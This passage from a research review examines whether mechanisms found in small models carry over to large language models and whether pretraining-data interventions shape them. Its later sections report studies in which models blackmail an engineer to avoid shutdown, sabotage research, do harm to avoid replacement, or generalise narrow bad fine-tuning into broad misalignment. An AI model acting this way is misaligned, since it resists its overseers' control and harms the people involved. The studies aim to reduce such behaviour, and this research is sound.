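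Nadkarni and colleagues also tried to teach a model facts one checkpoint before it had originally learned them, by moving the documents that mentioned both names earlier in training. Accuracy rose but did not reach 100%, so adding relevant documents did not guarantee that the model would learn a fact. Like the bracket retraining, this study measured only answers, so it does not show whether the models stored or retrieved the facts differently.

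Repeated runs from the same checkpoint, with the same data in the same order, gave different results, so the researchers ran each condition in this experiment five times. They attribute the variation to noise from splitting the work across many processors. At this scale, fixing the seed may not be enough to make a run reproducible.

### How much control the experiments show

The interventions differ greatly in how much of the data the researchers changed.

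| Experiment | Share of training data changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation (Qin and colleagues) | Up to half | Decided the rule for all 50 seeds when centre-embedding was absent |
| Almost-nested strings (Wang and Murfet) | 18% | Eliminated nesting |
| Almost-equal strings (Wang and Murfet) | About a third | Made nesting more common, but far from universal |
| Deleting or repeating influential text (Chen, Luo and Pan) | Up to 10% of one stretch | Changed when induction heads formed |
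| Removing documents with both names (Nadkarni and colleagues) | 0.5% to 4.7% of one stretch | Suppressed some learning |
| Removing documents with either name (Nadkarni and colleagues) | 17% to 44% of one stretch | Suppressed all the targeted learning |

Training data often determined which mechanism formed, but the clearest successes came from large changes to it. Changing 18% of K2-Horizon's pretraining data would mean replacing about 2.7 trillion tokens.

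The total share may be the wrong measure, though, because most of a frontier dataset has no bearing on any particular pair of rules. If one token in 10,000 were relevant, a developer would need to rewrite only about 1.5 billion tokens to change all of the relevant data. Finding those tokens would be harder. Even for facts about France, which are unusually easy to search for, removing the documents that mentioned both names left much of the learning intact, and nobody has a comparable search term for text that teaches a model to be honest.

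The researchers also knew in advance which rules would compete, and had built tests to tell them apart. Even so, a third rule appeared in the bracket task, and one intervention worked for an unexpected reason. A frontier developer might have one or two rival mechanisms in mind for a behaviour such as honesty, without knowing whether the list is complete.

Preventing a mechanism was also more reliable than producing one. Researchers could stop every model from learning the hierarchical rule or nesting, and could almost eliminate induction heads, but they only raised the odds when they tried to produce nesting or teach a fact early. This may be partly because withholding the evidence for a complex rule is easier than making every run learn it. For safety, this suggests that data interventions may be better at preventing an unwanted mechanism than at instilling a wanted one, provided that the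 developer can find nearly all the data that teaches the unwanted one. If the unwanted mechanism is the simpler one, as the linear rule was, there may be no such data to withhold.

### Which regime frontier data resembles

Qin and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to larger models or to training on many tasks. Frontier data also differ from all their datasets in being both extremely diverse and extremely mixed. In the grammar experiments, high diversity made runs stable, but mixing sentences that favour different rules made them unstable.

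For question formation itself, frontier data probably lead to a stable outcome. The small models were unstable because no training question separated the two rules, so the copied statements could push a model toward either one. Web text contains many questions such as "Is the man who is waiting happy?", which count against the linear rule, so which rule the rest of the mixture favours should matter much less.

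The unstable regime may be a better guide to rules that frontier data support about equally. In the earlier example, few training examples may separate telling the truth from saying what raters will believe, and the indirect evidence supports both, since web text includes careful corrections of popular errors as well as writing that flatters its readers. More diversity would not necessarily help, because in the grammar task diverse data also made models settle on the wrong rule when the proportions favoured it.

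A large model might also learn both rules, since it has the capacity to do so and enough contextual cues to apply each to a different kind of text. Two runs could then behave the same way on most prompts but differ in which texts they apply each rule to, and a test with one style of prompt would not detect the difference.

The swings that Qin and colleagues observed are visible within a single run, so a developer with a test that separates two rules could look for them across saved checkpoints. Large swings would suggest that the final rule depends on when training stops. A steady score would be less informative, because with mixed data some seeds settled firmly on one rule and others on its rival.

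## Small-model mechanisms in large trained models

Researchers can rarely repeat a large training run, but they can search finished large models for mechanisms first found in small ones. These searches show how well extrapolation from small models has worked so far. The general form of a mechanism has usually been the same in large models, but its details and importance have often changed.

### Addition

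Toy networks trained on modular addition represent numbers as points on several circles, with frequencies that vary with the random seed, and combine the circles to find the answer. Ordinary addition does not wrap around, so it was not obvious that language models would use circles for it.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for Fourier features in GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. They fine-tuned it to add numbers up to 260, and it got 99.7% of test sums right. Some parts of the model favoured numbers close to the answer, while others favoured numbers with the right remainder on division by 2, 5 or 10. For 15 + 93, the first group favours numbers near 108, and the second favours even numbers and numbers ending in 8. The nearest other numbers ending in 8 are 98 and 118, so a rough estimate of the sum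 is enough to identify 108.

The remainders appeared as waves, as in the toy networks, mostly with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. When Zhou and colleagues filtered the short-period waves out of the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78%, and the wrong answers were off by less than 6. Filtering the long-period waves out of the MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that follow attention, reduced accuracy to 36%, and the wrong answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100.

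Two larger models, Phi-2 (2.7 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion), showed similar waves without fine-tuning. GPT-4's wrong answers were always off by a multiple of 10, which would fit the same mechanism. But forgetting to carry a 1 also gives an error of 10, so this is weak evidence about what GPT-4 does internally.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B each represent a number as a generalised helix, which combines circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a straight line that tracks the number's size. To test this in GPT-J, they changed one number in a sum, then restored the model's internal activity for the original number. Restoring only the fitted nine-component helix recovered about 86% as much support for the original answer as restoring all of that activity.

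Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method a clock because the model ends up with a helix for a + b. However, they could not isolate the step that combines the helices for a and b into this one. The clock and pizza algorithms differ at that step, where the clock multiplies and the pizza averages. The evidence therefore supports the more abstract description, rotations at several periods, but doesn't show which of the two algorithms the models use. The helix for a + b also had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

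*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) studied a similar set of models but concluded that they solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" spread across individual neurons. One of its example neurons promotes outputs such as "5", "05", "005" and "905". The two accounts are partly compatible, because a wave of period 10 that peaks at 5 also favours numbers ending in 5. They could still predict different errors. A collection of heuristics should fail where few of them apply, whereas a complete algorithm should work about equally well on every sum.

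In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024 whose size is undisclosed, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer. Another found the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which did not match the computation they had traced.

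| Feature of the toy networks | What researchers found in language models |
|---|---|
| Waves at several periods that together pick out the answer | Present in GPT-2-XL, Phi-2, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Periods that vary with the seed | Periods of 2, 5 and 10 recur across models |
| A step that multiplies or averages the inputs | Not isolated |
| No estimate of the answer's size | A separate estimate in GPT-2-XL and Claude 3.5 Haiku |
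| No lookup of digit pairs | A lookup in Claude 3.5 Haiku |

The periods vary less across the language models than they did across the toy networks, probably because numbers in ordinary text are written in base ten, which favours periods that divide evenly into 10 or 100. The richer data seem to have favoured some periods over others that worked equally well in the toy task, as the theory of mechanism selection would suggest.

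### Induction heads and learning from examples

Small models were a good guide to which circuit would form in the case of induction heads, but a poorer guide to how much it would matter. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that these heads produce most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input, in transformers of any size. The paper had strong causal evidence for small models, but its evidence for larger ones, up to 13 billion weights, was mostly that the heads and the ability appeared at the same time in training.

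A later proposal attributes much of in-context learning to function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a set of examples demonstrates. In the input "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", the word "big" has not appeared earlier, so an induction head has nothing to copy, but a function-vector head can still encode the task of giving opposites.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) reports the effects of disabling induction heads and function-vector heads separately in 12 models of up to about 7 billion weights. Performance on tasks taught by a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Someone extrapolating from small models would therefore have been right that large models have induction heads but wrong about which heads matter most for these tasks.

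The two studies also measured different things. Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts text late in a passage with how well it predicts text early on, which rewards copying names and phrases. Yin and Steinhardt tested tasks such as giving a word's opposite. Induction heads could matter a great deal for one measure and little for the other.

Many function-vector heads started training as induction heads and changed role later. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the more complex one form. Even a correct identification of a head's function midway through training could therefore be a poor guide to what that head does in the finished model.

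### Circuits across sizes and families

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed several circuits through training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Components with the same function appeared after similar numbers of training tokens in models of different sizes. Individual attention heads sometimes stopped doing a job and others took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models tended to have larger circuits. These results support transferring findings about how circuits function and when they develop, but give much less support for transferring a list of particular heads.

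Very small models can be poor guides to larger ones because they cannot do the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits in five Pythia models. The four with 160 million to 1.4 billion weights were at least 92.9% accurate, but the one with 70 million scored between 30% and 67% and differed from the others on several measures.

The Pythia models all learned from the same collection of text. Schiffman compared a more varied group of six models: three GPT-2 models with 124 to 774 million weights, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. These four families differ in architecture, training text and tokenizer. Schiffman applied core extraction, the method used earlier on toy networks, to two language tasks.

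The first was making a verb agree with its subject. In all six models, a single direction in the later layers was enough to separate singular from plural. Schiffman scored the models by the probability that a plural subject produced a stronger preference for plural verbs than a singular subject did, so guessing would score 0.5. Keeping only this direction gave scores of at least 0.91, and reversing it gave 0.10 or less. After "The key next to the cabinets", for example, reversing the direction cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

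Positions along this direction had correlations of 0.62 to 0.94 between families, compared with 0.92 to 0.97 among the GPT-2 models. Some agreement is unavoidable because any model that chooses verbs correctly must first separate singular from plural. But the intervention also changed verbs that Schiffman had not used to find the direction, so the direction seems to represent grammatical number more generally. Removing it pushed scores to 0.25 or lower instead of 0.5, so other parts of the model must still carry some information about number.

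The second task was the name-tracking task from the GPT-2 seed comparison, in which the model must supply the name that appeared only once. This takes more than one step, and a core at the last word alone did not capture it. Reversing that core changed the answer, but removing it left performance mostly intact. Schiffman then extracted cores at both the repeated name and the last word. Keeping only these two cores preserved the behaviour, and removing both reduced performance to near chance. The smallest pairs that passed both tests had 16 to 143 dimensions in total.

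Schiffman next fitted a linear rule that predicts the second core from the first. When an intervention changed the first core, a model's own rule explained an average of 77% of the response in the second. A rule from another model explained 60% after the two models' activity was aligned, compared with 0% when the alignment was shuffled.

Part of that result would follow from the alignment alone, since two models that line up at both positions must have similar relations between those positions. But the test measured responses to an intervention, and similar activity on ordinary text does not guarantee similar responses. The result is therefore some of the best evidence here that large models from different families share a computation as well as a representation. It may not extend beyond simple tasks, because *Convergence Without Understanding* found no such agreement in how models turn inputs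 into decisions.

### Carrying tools from one model to another

If models share mechanisms, a tool built for one should work in another. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 110 pairs from 11 instruction-tuned models with 1 to 72 billion weights. One tool was a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Adding this direction to a model's activity makes it refuse harmless requests. To transfer the direction between two models, the researchers ran both on the same prompts and fitted a linear map from one model's activity to the other's.

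A second tool scored multiple-choice answers by how correct they seemed. The table shows each transferred tool's effect as a share of the effect of the receiving model's own tool.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Science questions | Questions about common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| The same, plus prompts like those the tool works on | 102% | 88% | 98% |
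| Maths word problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |

A negative figure means that the tool did worse than the model without it. Random directions reproduced at most 1% of the refusal effect.

Model size made little difference to how well refusal directions transferred once the map included relevant prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, a direction from Llama 3.2 1B had 101% of the effect of the larger model's own direction. The two models are not independent, because Meta pruned the smaller one from an 8B model and trained it partly on the outputs of larger ones. But directions transferred equally well between model families.

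The 102% is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks. A map fitted on harmful and harmless prompts captures where the receiving model represents each kind, so it could rebuild that model's own refusal direction from any source that distinguishes them. Armstrong and colleagues could build a nearly perfect refusal direction in the receiving model from just 16 prompts of each kind. The transfer may therefore show only that both models distinguish harmful from harmless requests, though Armstrong and colleagues take it as evidence that the mechanism corresponds. The 54% from the map fitted on ordinary questions is probably a better measure of what the models share.

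The maps also failed outside the material used to fit them. Within one subject, a map explained about 48% of the variation in the receiving model's activity. On other subjects, its predictions were usually worse than always guessing the average. Checking a correspondence on ordinary prompts therefore gives little assurance that it holds on unusual ones, which alignment researchers often care about most.

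Other results are less favourable. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Syed in which a direction linked to misalignment changed behaviour when transferred between model families, but random directions changed it about as much. They also cite Agarwal's finding that transfer works for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and degrades in smaller ones. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, the two smallest receiving models did not show this decline for refusal. They did not test whether circuits transfer.

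### A change near one billion weights

Xu (2026), in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, gives a more direct warning about extrapolation. A language model's output layer is much more sensitive to some directions of internal activity than to others. Xu recorded a model's internal state for each of 1,000 texts and tested whether the distances between these states are better preserved in those directions than in random ones. If they are, the geometry of the states is organised for prediction.

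Xu tracked three Pythia models through training, with 160M, 410M and 1B weights. Most of their layers were organised this way within the first 1,000 steps. The two smaller models lost this organisation in their late layers from around step 96,000 of 143,000. By the end, the strongly read directions in one part of the 410M model did 32 standard deviations worse than random ones. The 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B models kept their organisation, while one layer of the 1.4B model was borderline. Loss on held-out text fell smoothly in all three tracked models, so it did not reveal the difference.

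The Pythia seed sweeps stop at 410M, below the size at which the change occurs, so their findings about late layers near the end of training could reflect a problem that larger models do not have. This concern applies less to findings about early training, such as when previous-token heads appear.

However, the change may not affect what the models compute. Xu restored the organisation in the 160M and 410M models by removing a few dominant directions of activity, which suggests it was masked rather than destroyed. A simple classifier could still identify a news story's topic from the affected layers of the 410M model about 85% of the time.

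The threshold is also uncertain because Pythia's width, the number of dimensions in its residual stream, jumps from 1,024 at 410M to 2,048 at 1B, with no model in between. The three models from other families were all at least 2,048 wide, so the loss in narrow models could be peculiar to Pythia. Xu attributes the loss to limited capacity but did not test that explanation by intervening on the models.

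Other measures of geometry do not all change at the same model size, so there may be no single size above which small-model results stop applying. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found the same sequence of three phases in Pythia models from 160M to 12B and in OLMo models from 1B to 7B. *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (2026) found one link between geometry and brain activity that became consistent only in larger models such as Pythia-1B. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) found that parameter count alone only weakly predicted how tree-like a model's representations were, and that the effect of size reversed between subjects.

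Comparisons between large models can also miss differences in the rules the models follow. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models agree on which texts are similar. The correlation was about 0.53 across all texts but only about 0.10 within very small neighbourhoods of similar texts. Rival rules often give different results on close neighbours, such as a sentence and the same sentence with subject and object swapped, so broad agreement would not reveal which rule each model follows.

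### Which mechanisms researchers look for

The cases studied so far probably make transfer look easier than it is. Addition, copying, verb agreement and name tracking are simple skills with clear right answers, and most are useful on a wide range of text. Researchers often looked for the mechanisms behind them in large models because earlier work had made those mechanisms easy to recognise.

Suppose small models contain 100 mechanisms, of which 30 are simple and widely useful. If 90% of those 30 also appear in large models, and 20% of the other 70 do, the overall rate is 41%. Researchers who studied only the simple ones would report 90%. Nobody knows the real numbers, because there is no list of small-model mechanisms from which to draw a fair sample.

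The methods add to this bias. Schiffman notes that extracting a core from a multi-purpose model requires a precise hypothesis, so the method is unlikely to find a mechanism nobody has thought of. A failed search for a small-model circuit in a large model is also harder to interpret than a successful one, because the circuit may be absent or may take a form the search cannot detect.

In most of these cases, ordinary text also favours the mechanism that the models learned. Small transformers trained by Qin and colleagues often made verbs agree with the nearest noun when few training sentences counted against that rule. Schiffman's models all learned from large collections of text, which contain many sentences that count against it, such as "The key to the cabinets is here". The models' similarity to one another on grammatical number is therefore good evidence that broad data determine which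 rule is learned in such cases, but poor evidence about cases where competing rules fit even broad data equally well.

### Agreement between finished models and control through data

Even a fair sample of finished models would mostly measure convergence, not its cause. Models from different companies learn from overlapping web text and often receive similar post-training, so their agreement may come from the data, as may agreement between models trained from different random seeds.

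Zhou and colleagues made one of the few relevant comparisons and found that the same architecture learned different mechanisms for addition from different training data. They trained a network with GPT-2-XL's architecture from random weights on addition problems alone. It reached 94.4% accuracy but had none of the periodic features found in the pretrained model. It estimated the answer's size without separately computing the last digit, so its errors were often off by one.

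They traced much of the effect to the model's input vectors for number tokens. GPT-2 small, trained from scratch on addition, reached only 54% accuracy. When they gave it number vectors from a pretrained model and held them fixed, it reached 100% with all five seeds.

The toy networks developed waves while learning only modular addition, in which sums wrap around. GPT-2-XL did not develop them from ordinary addition alone and needed general pretraining first. The toy networks correctly predicted much of the structure in GPT-2-XL, but that structure seems to have had a different cause there, so the toy networks may be a poor guide to what would change it.

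The comparison is extreme because it removed all the general text. It shows that data can determine the mechanism for addition, but provides little evidence about whether a small edit to a pretraining dataset could do so. The language models that researchers compared had mostly learned from text that writes numbers in base ten. Text in base twelve would presumably favour periods such as 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, but only training a model on such text could test that.

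## Data interventions followed by post-training

Most small-model experiments end with the training run that contains the intervention. A frontier developer who edits the pretraining data still has to post-train the model, and any stage of post-training could strengthen, erase or reverse the effect. In 2026, researchers tracked interventions through these later stages and found examples of all three outcomes.

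### Writing about AI in the pretraining data

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models behave worse because so much of their training text describes badly behaved AIs. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied the material about AI. One model learned from the ordinary text. For another, they removed the documents that a blocklist flagged as about AI or sinister non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining data, and repeated other text to fill the gap. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

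The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers generated synthetic documents that matched 2,671 of the questions, but generated none for the other 1,503.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
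|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents worked about as well on questions without matching documents as on questions with them, so the model had not just memorised answers. The misaligned documents had little effect, which is puzzling because there were about as many of them as aligned ones. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect a weak preference more than a misaligned tendency.

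In the small-model experiments, withholding data was more reliable than adding it, but here adding 1% did more than removing 9%. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model had seen almost no examples of an AI in a high-stakes situation, while many of the aligned documents showed an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it.

All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference training on 270,000 pairs of responses. Both stages included safety examples. With a system prompt instructing it to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on aligned documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

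The model trained on misaligned documents also ended up with a lower rate than the ordinary model, with or without the system prompt. Nobody could have predicted this from the base models, where the same documents had raised the rate or left it unchanged. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

The reversal also depended on timing. When the researchers added misaligned documents only near the end of base-model training, the increase in misaligned choices survived post-training. So similar documents had opposite effects depending on when the model saw them, which is consistent with high path dependence. But the late versions used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, so the amount may also matter.

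Aligned documents worked whether the model trained on them throughout or only in the final 1% of training. After post-training, the rates were 13.2% and 15.2%, respectively. The late version used 500 million synthetic tokens and needed no new pretraining run, so a developer could try it on an existing base model.

The error bars in this study cover only variation across eight prompt wordings, because each condition had one seed. The benefit of aligned documents is unlikely to be a fluke, because it appeared when the researchers added them throughout training, only in midtraining, or only at the end, and when they combined them with filtering. The reversal is much less certain because it depends on a single pretraining run. None of the models went through reinforcement learning, and K2-Horizon's pretraining used about 30 times as many tokens as theirs.

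### Training Claude on documents and stories

Anthropic has tried a similar approach on its own models. In a fictional test, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this mainly to a gap in safety training, which was then almost entirely chat. They argue that when the model had to act as an agent using tools, it fell back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI would do. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

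The researchers therefore tried to change what the model had learned about how AIs behave. They trained it on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of ordinary conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

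To see whether such gains last, Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a model in the class of Haiku, Anthropic's smaller models. Three of the versions had already trained on constitution documents. The reinforcement learning tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, and the document-trained versions kept their advantage. This is the best evidence so far that a document intervention can survive reinforcement learning, but the rewards favoured the same behaviour as the documents. Longer training on coding or research tasks might not favour that behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

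Another of their experiments is closer to the BERT result. They fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passed up a tempting but unethical shortcut, in scenarios much like the test. The misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. They got similar results from just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

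Refusing a bribe in one scenario is consistent with many rules, including a narrow one about similar scenarios. Explaining the reasons for refusing probably rules out some of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test, reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This is not a controlled comparison, because the two models differ in other ways, but it suggests that a production model can also pass a familiar test without learning the general rule its developers wanted.

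Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Opus 4.5 and reports improvements. Those models are the closest anyone has come to testing the approach in a frontier run, but they also received other changes to their data and rewards, so their improvement doesn't show how much the documents contributed. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale and no complete mechanistic explanation of why they work.

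### Identical fine-tuning, different generalisation

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether training a model on documents first can determine what it later learns from ambiguous examples. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations, in which an assistant stated cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone could have these preferences because they value affordability, favour American things, or just like the taste.

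Before fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and it later preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The other had trained on documents that explained them by attachment to America, and it later took more pro-American positions on political questions. These results are averages over four seeds.

The cheese experiment is a large-model counterpart to Qin and colleagues' grammar experiment. In both, the examples of the behaviour fit more than one rule, and other data determined which rule the model learned. Those data were only indirect evidence in the grammar experiment, whereas the documents in the cheese experiment stated the intended value outright. The cheese experiment is therefore good evidence that developers can influence generalisation when they can put the desired rule into words, but weaker evidence on whether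 they could do so with indirect data.

Li, Wichers and colleagues then tried a more realistic case, using two Qwen models with 32 billion weights each. The documents explained why an AI should accept being replaced, and the fine-tuning data consisted of short conversations. In the test, the model managed a company's email, discovered that it might be replaced, and could do harm to prevent this. Training on both the documents and the conversations reduced misaligned behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14% respectively. These figures are also averages over four seeds.

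The advantage of training on the documents may shrink as post-training grows. The researchers increased the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000, using one seed. In Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with written reasoning eventually worked as well without the documents as with them, and misalignment approached zero in both cases. The written reasoning probably taught much of what the documents had taught. A harder test might still reveal a difference.

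These interventions are much smaller than those in the small-model experiments. The documents came to 41 million tokens, about 0.0003% of K2-Horizon's pretraining data, whereas Wang and Murfet changed 18% of the training data to eliminate the nesting rule. An intervention seems to need far less data when its documents come late in training and directly address the behaviour, but how long the effect lasts is an open question.

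### Whether later training washes the behaviour out

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested this on two Qwen3-32B models that Li, Wichers and colleagues had released. One had only the alignment fine-tuning, and the other had trained on the documents first. They continued training both on generic questions that Qwen3-32B itself had answered. Nothing in this data argued for or against the behaviour.

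Both models drifted back towards their original misbehaviour. At their worst points, the model without the documents had lost 88% of its improvement and the model with them had lost 39%. If alignment training had cut a model's misalignment rate from 54% to 4%, losing 88% of that improvement would raise the rate to 48%, and losing 39% would raise it to about 24%.

Scores on a set of difficult science questions recovered during the same training, so a developer watching only capabilities would have thought the model was improving. De la Fuente and Conmy ran the test with one seed and no reinforcement learning, and they treat the figures as showing the direction of the effect rather than its exact size.

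The order of training mattered here too. Mixing the generic examples into the alignment fine-tuning from the start let the model keep both its science scores and its good behaviour. Adding such examples afterwards restored the science scores but eroded the behaviour. Many skills a developer wants to add late in training are unrelated to alignment, so mixing alignment data into the later stages may be safer than relying on the effects of an earlier stage to last.

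The experiments described so far differ from a production run in different ways:

| Study | Models | Training after the documents | Main differences from a production run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9B models trained from scratch | Fine-tuning and preference training | Much less data and no reinforcement learning |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Mostly Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, or their base models | Fine-tuning, then in one test reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Only part of the usual post-training |
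| Li, Wichers and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuning | No reinforcement learning |
| de la Fuente and Conmy | Qwen3-32B | Alignment fine-tuning, then unrelated fine-tuning | No reinforcement learning, and one seed |

Long reinforcement learning for capabilities is missing from all four. Whether that matters depends on what it does to a model.

### Does post-training select mechanisms or build them?

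Post-training may mostly select among mechanisms that pretraining has already built. If so, pretraining data would have a lasting influence, and findings about which mechanisms form in pretraining would remain relevant to the finished model. But long reinforcement learning may instead build new mechanisms, in which case studies of pretraining would miss some of what matters most.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a version of the first view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, in pretraining, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Rewarding a response makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it. This would explain why a few million tokens of stories can change behaviour in situations the stories never mention.

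Some internal evidence supports the idea. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into interpretable features, usually still work after post-training even when they were built on the base model. The direction of activity that separates the Assistant from other characters also exists before post-training, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. But Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would find mostly inherited features even if post-training had built many others.

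Anthropic's shorter account, *The persona selection model*, raises two doubts about its theory. Post-training might also give a model goals or agency that do not belong to any persona, and the theory might become less accurate as post-training scales up. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, and Marks and colleagues had not noticed the theory getting worse at predicting behaviour over that year, though they describe this as an intuition, not a measurement.

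Marks and colleagues also discuss a result that is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. Because the model was continuing the user's message, the Assistant's preferences should not have mattered. In one example, however, it gave 88% probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. The base model usually gave the two outcomes similar probabilities. Post-training therefore affected more than the Assistant's own replies, although Marks and colleagues do not consider such observations conclusive.

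Reinforcement learning can build mechanisms from scratch. Game-playing systems have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go starting from random weights and without any human games. The question is how much reinforcement learning builds new mechanisms when it starts from a capable language model.

Reinforcement learning could also add path dependence, because the model generates its own training data. A simple analogy is an urn with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another of the same colour. The colours stand for two strategies that earn equal reward, and each added ball stands for the training that follows a success. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that differs between runs, with every value between 0% and 100% equally likely. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, about 95% of runs settle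 between 43% and 57%.

In this model, runs diverge widely only if their initial habits are weak compared with the effect of each success, so strong habits from pretraining would keep runs similar. Real reinforcement learning may amplify early successes more than the urn does, but penalties for moving away from the starting model would reduce that amplification. Each of the two views may therefore be right about different behaviours, depending on how firmly pretraining has established them.

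### Reinforcement learning in chess models

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where they could check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, then fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about puzzles. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding the model only if it played the whole solution correctly. They ran this last stage on models of four sizes, starting from several pretraining checkpoints for each size.

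Models with lower pretraining loss solved puzzles better after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.93 at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning considered and 0.99 at the largest, so within this range, more reinforcement learning did not make the starting point matter less. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a 1-billion-weight language model on mathematics and applied reinforcement learning to 14 checkpoints. However, like the scaling results for K2-Horizon, these results concern only scores.

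Changes in the probabilities of individual moves are more informative. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured, as the selection view predicts. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. A chess position typically offers around 30 legal moves, so a probability that low is not much better than chance. These increases look more like new learning, although the model may have had the relevant skill without applying it to that position.

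On hard puzzles, the models also assigned more probability to some wrong moves they already favored, even though wrong moves earned no reward. If something similar happens in language models, an error learned in pretraining could persist through reinforcement learning, or even become more common, on problems the model rarely solves.

### Do separately misaligned models share a mechanism?

Most of the mechanism-level evidence about post-training comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared models that had become misaligned from different datasets. For each model, they calculated the direction in which its internal activity differed between misaligned and aligned answers, and these directions were very similar. *Emergent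 Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that most had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

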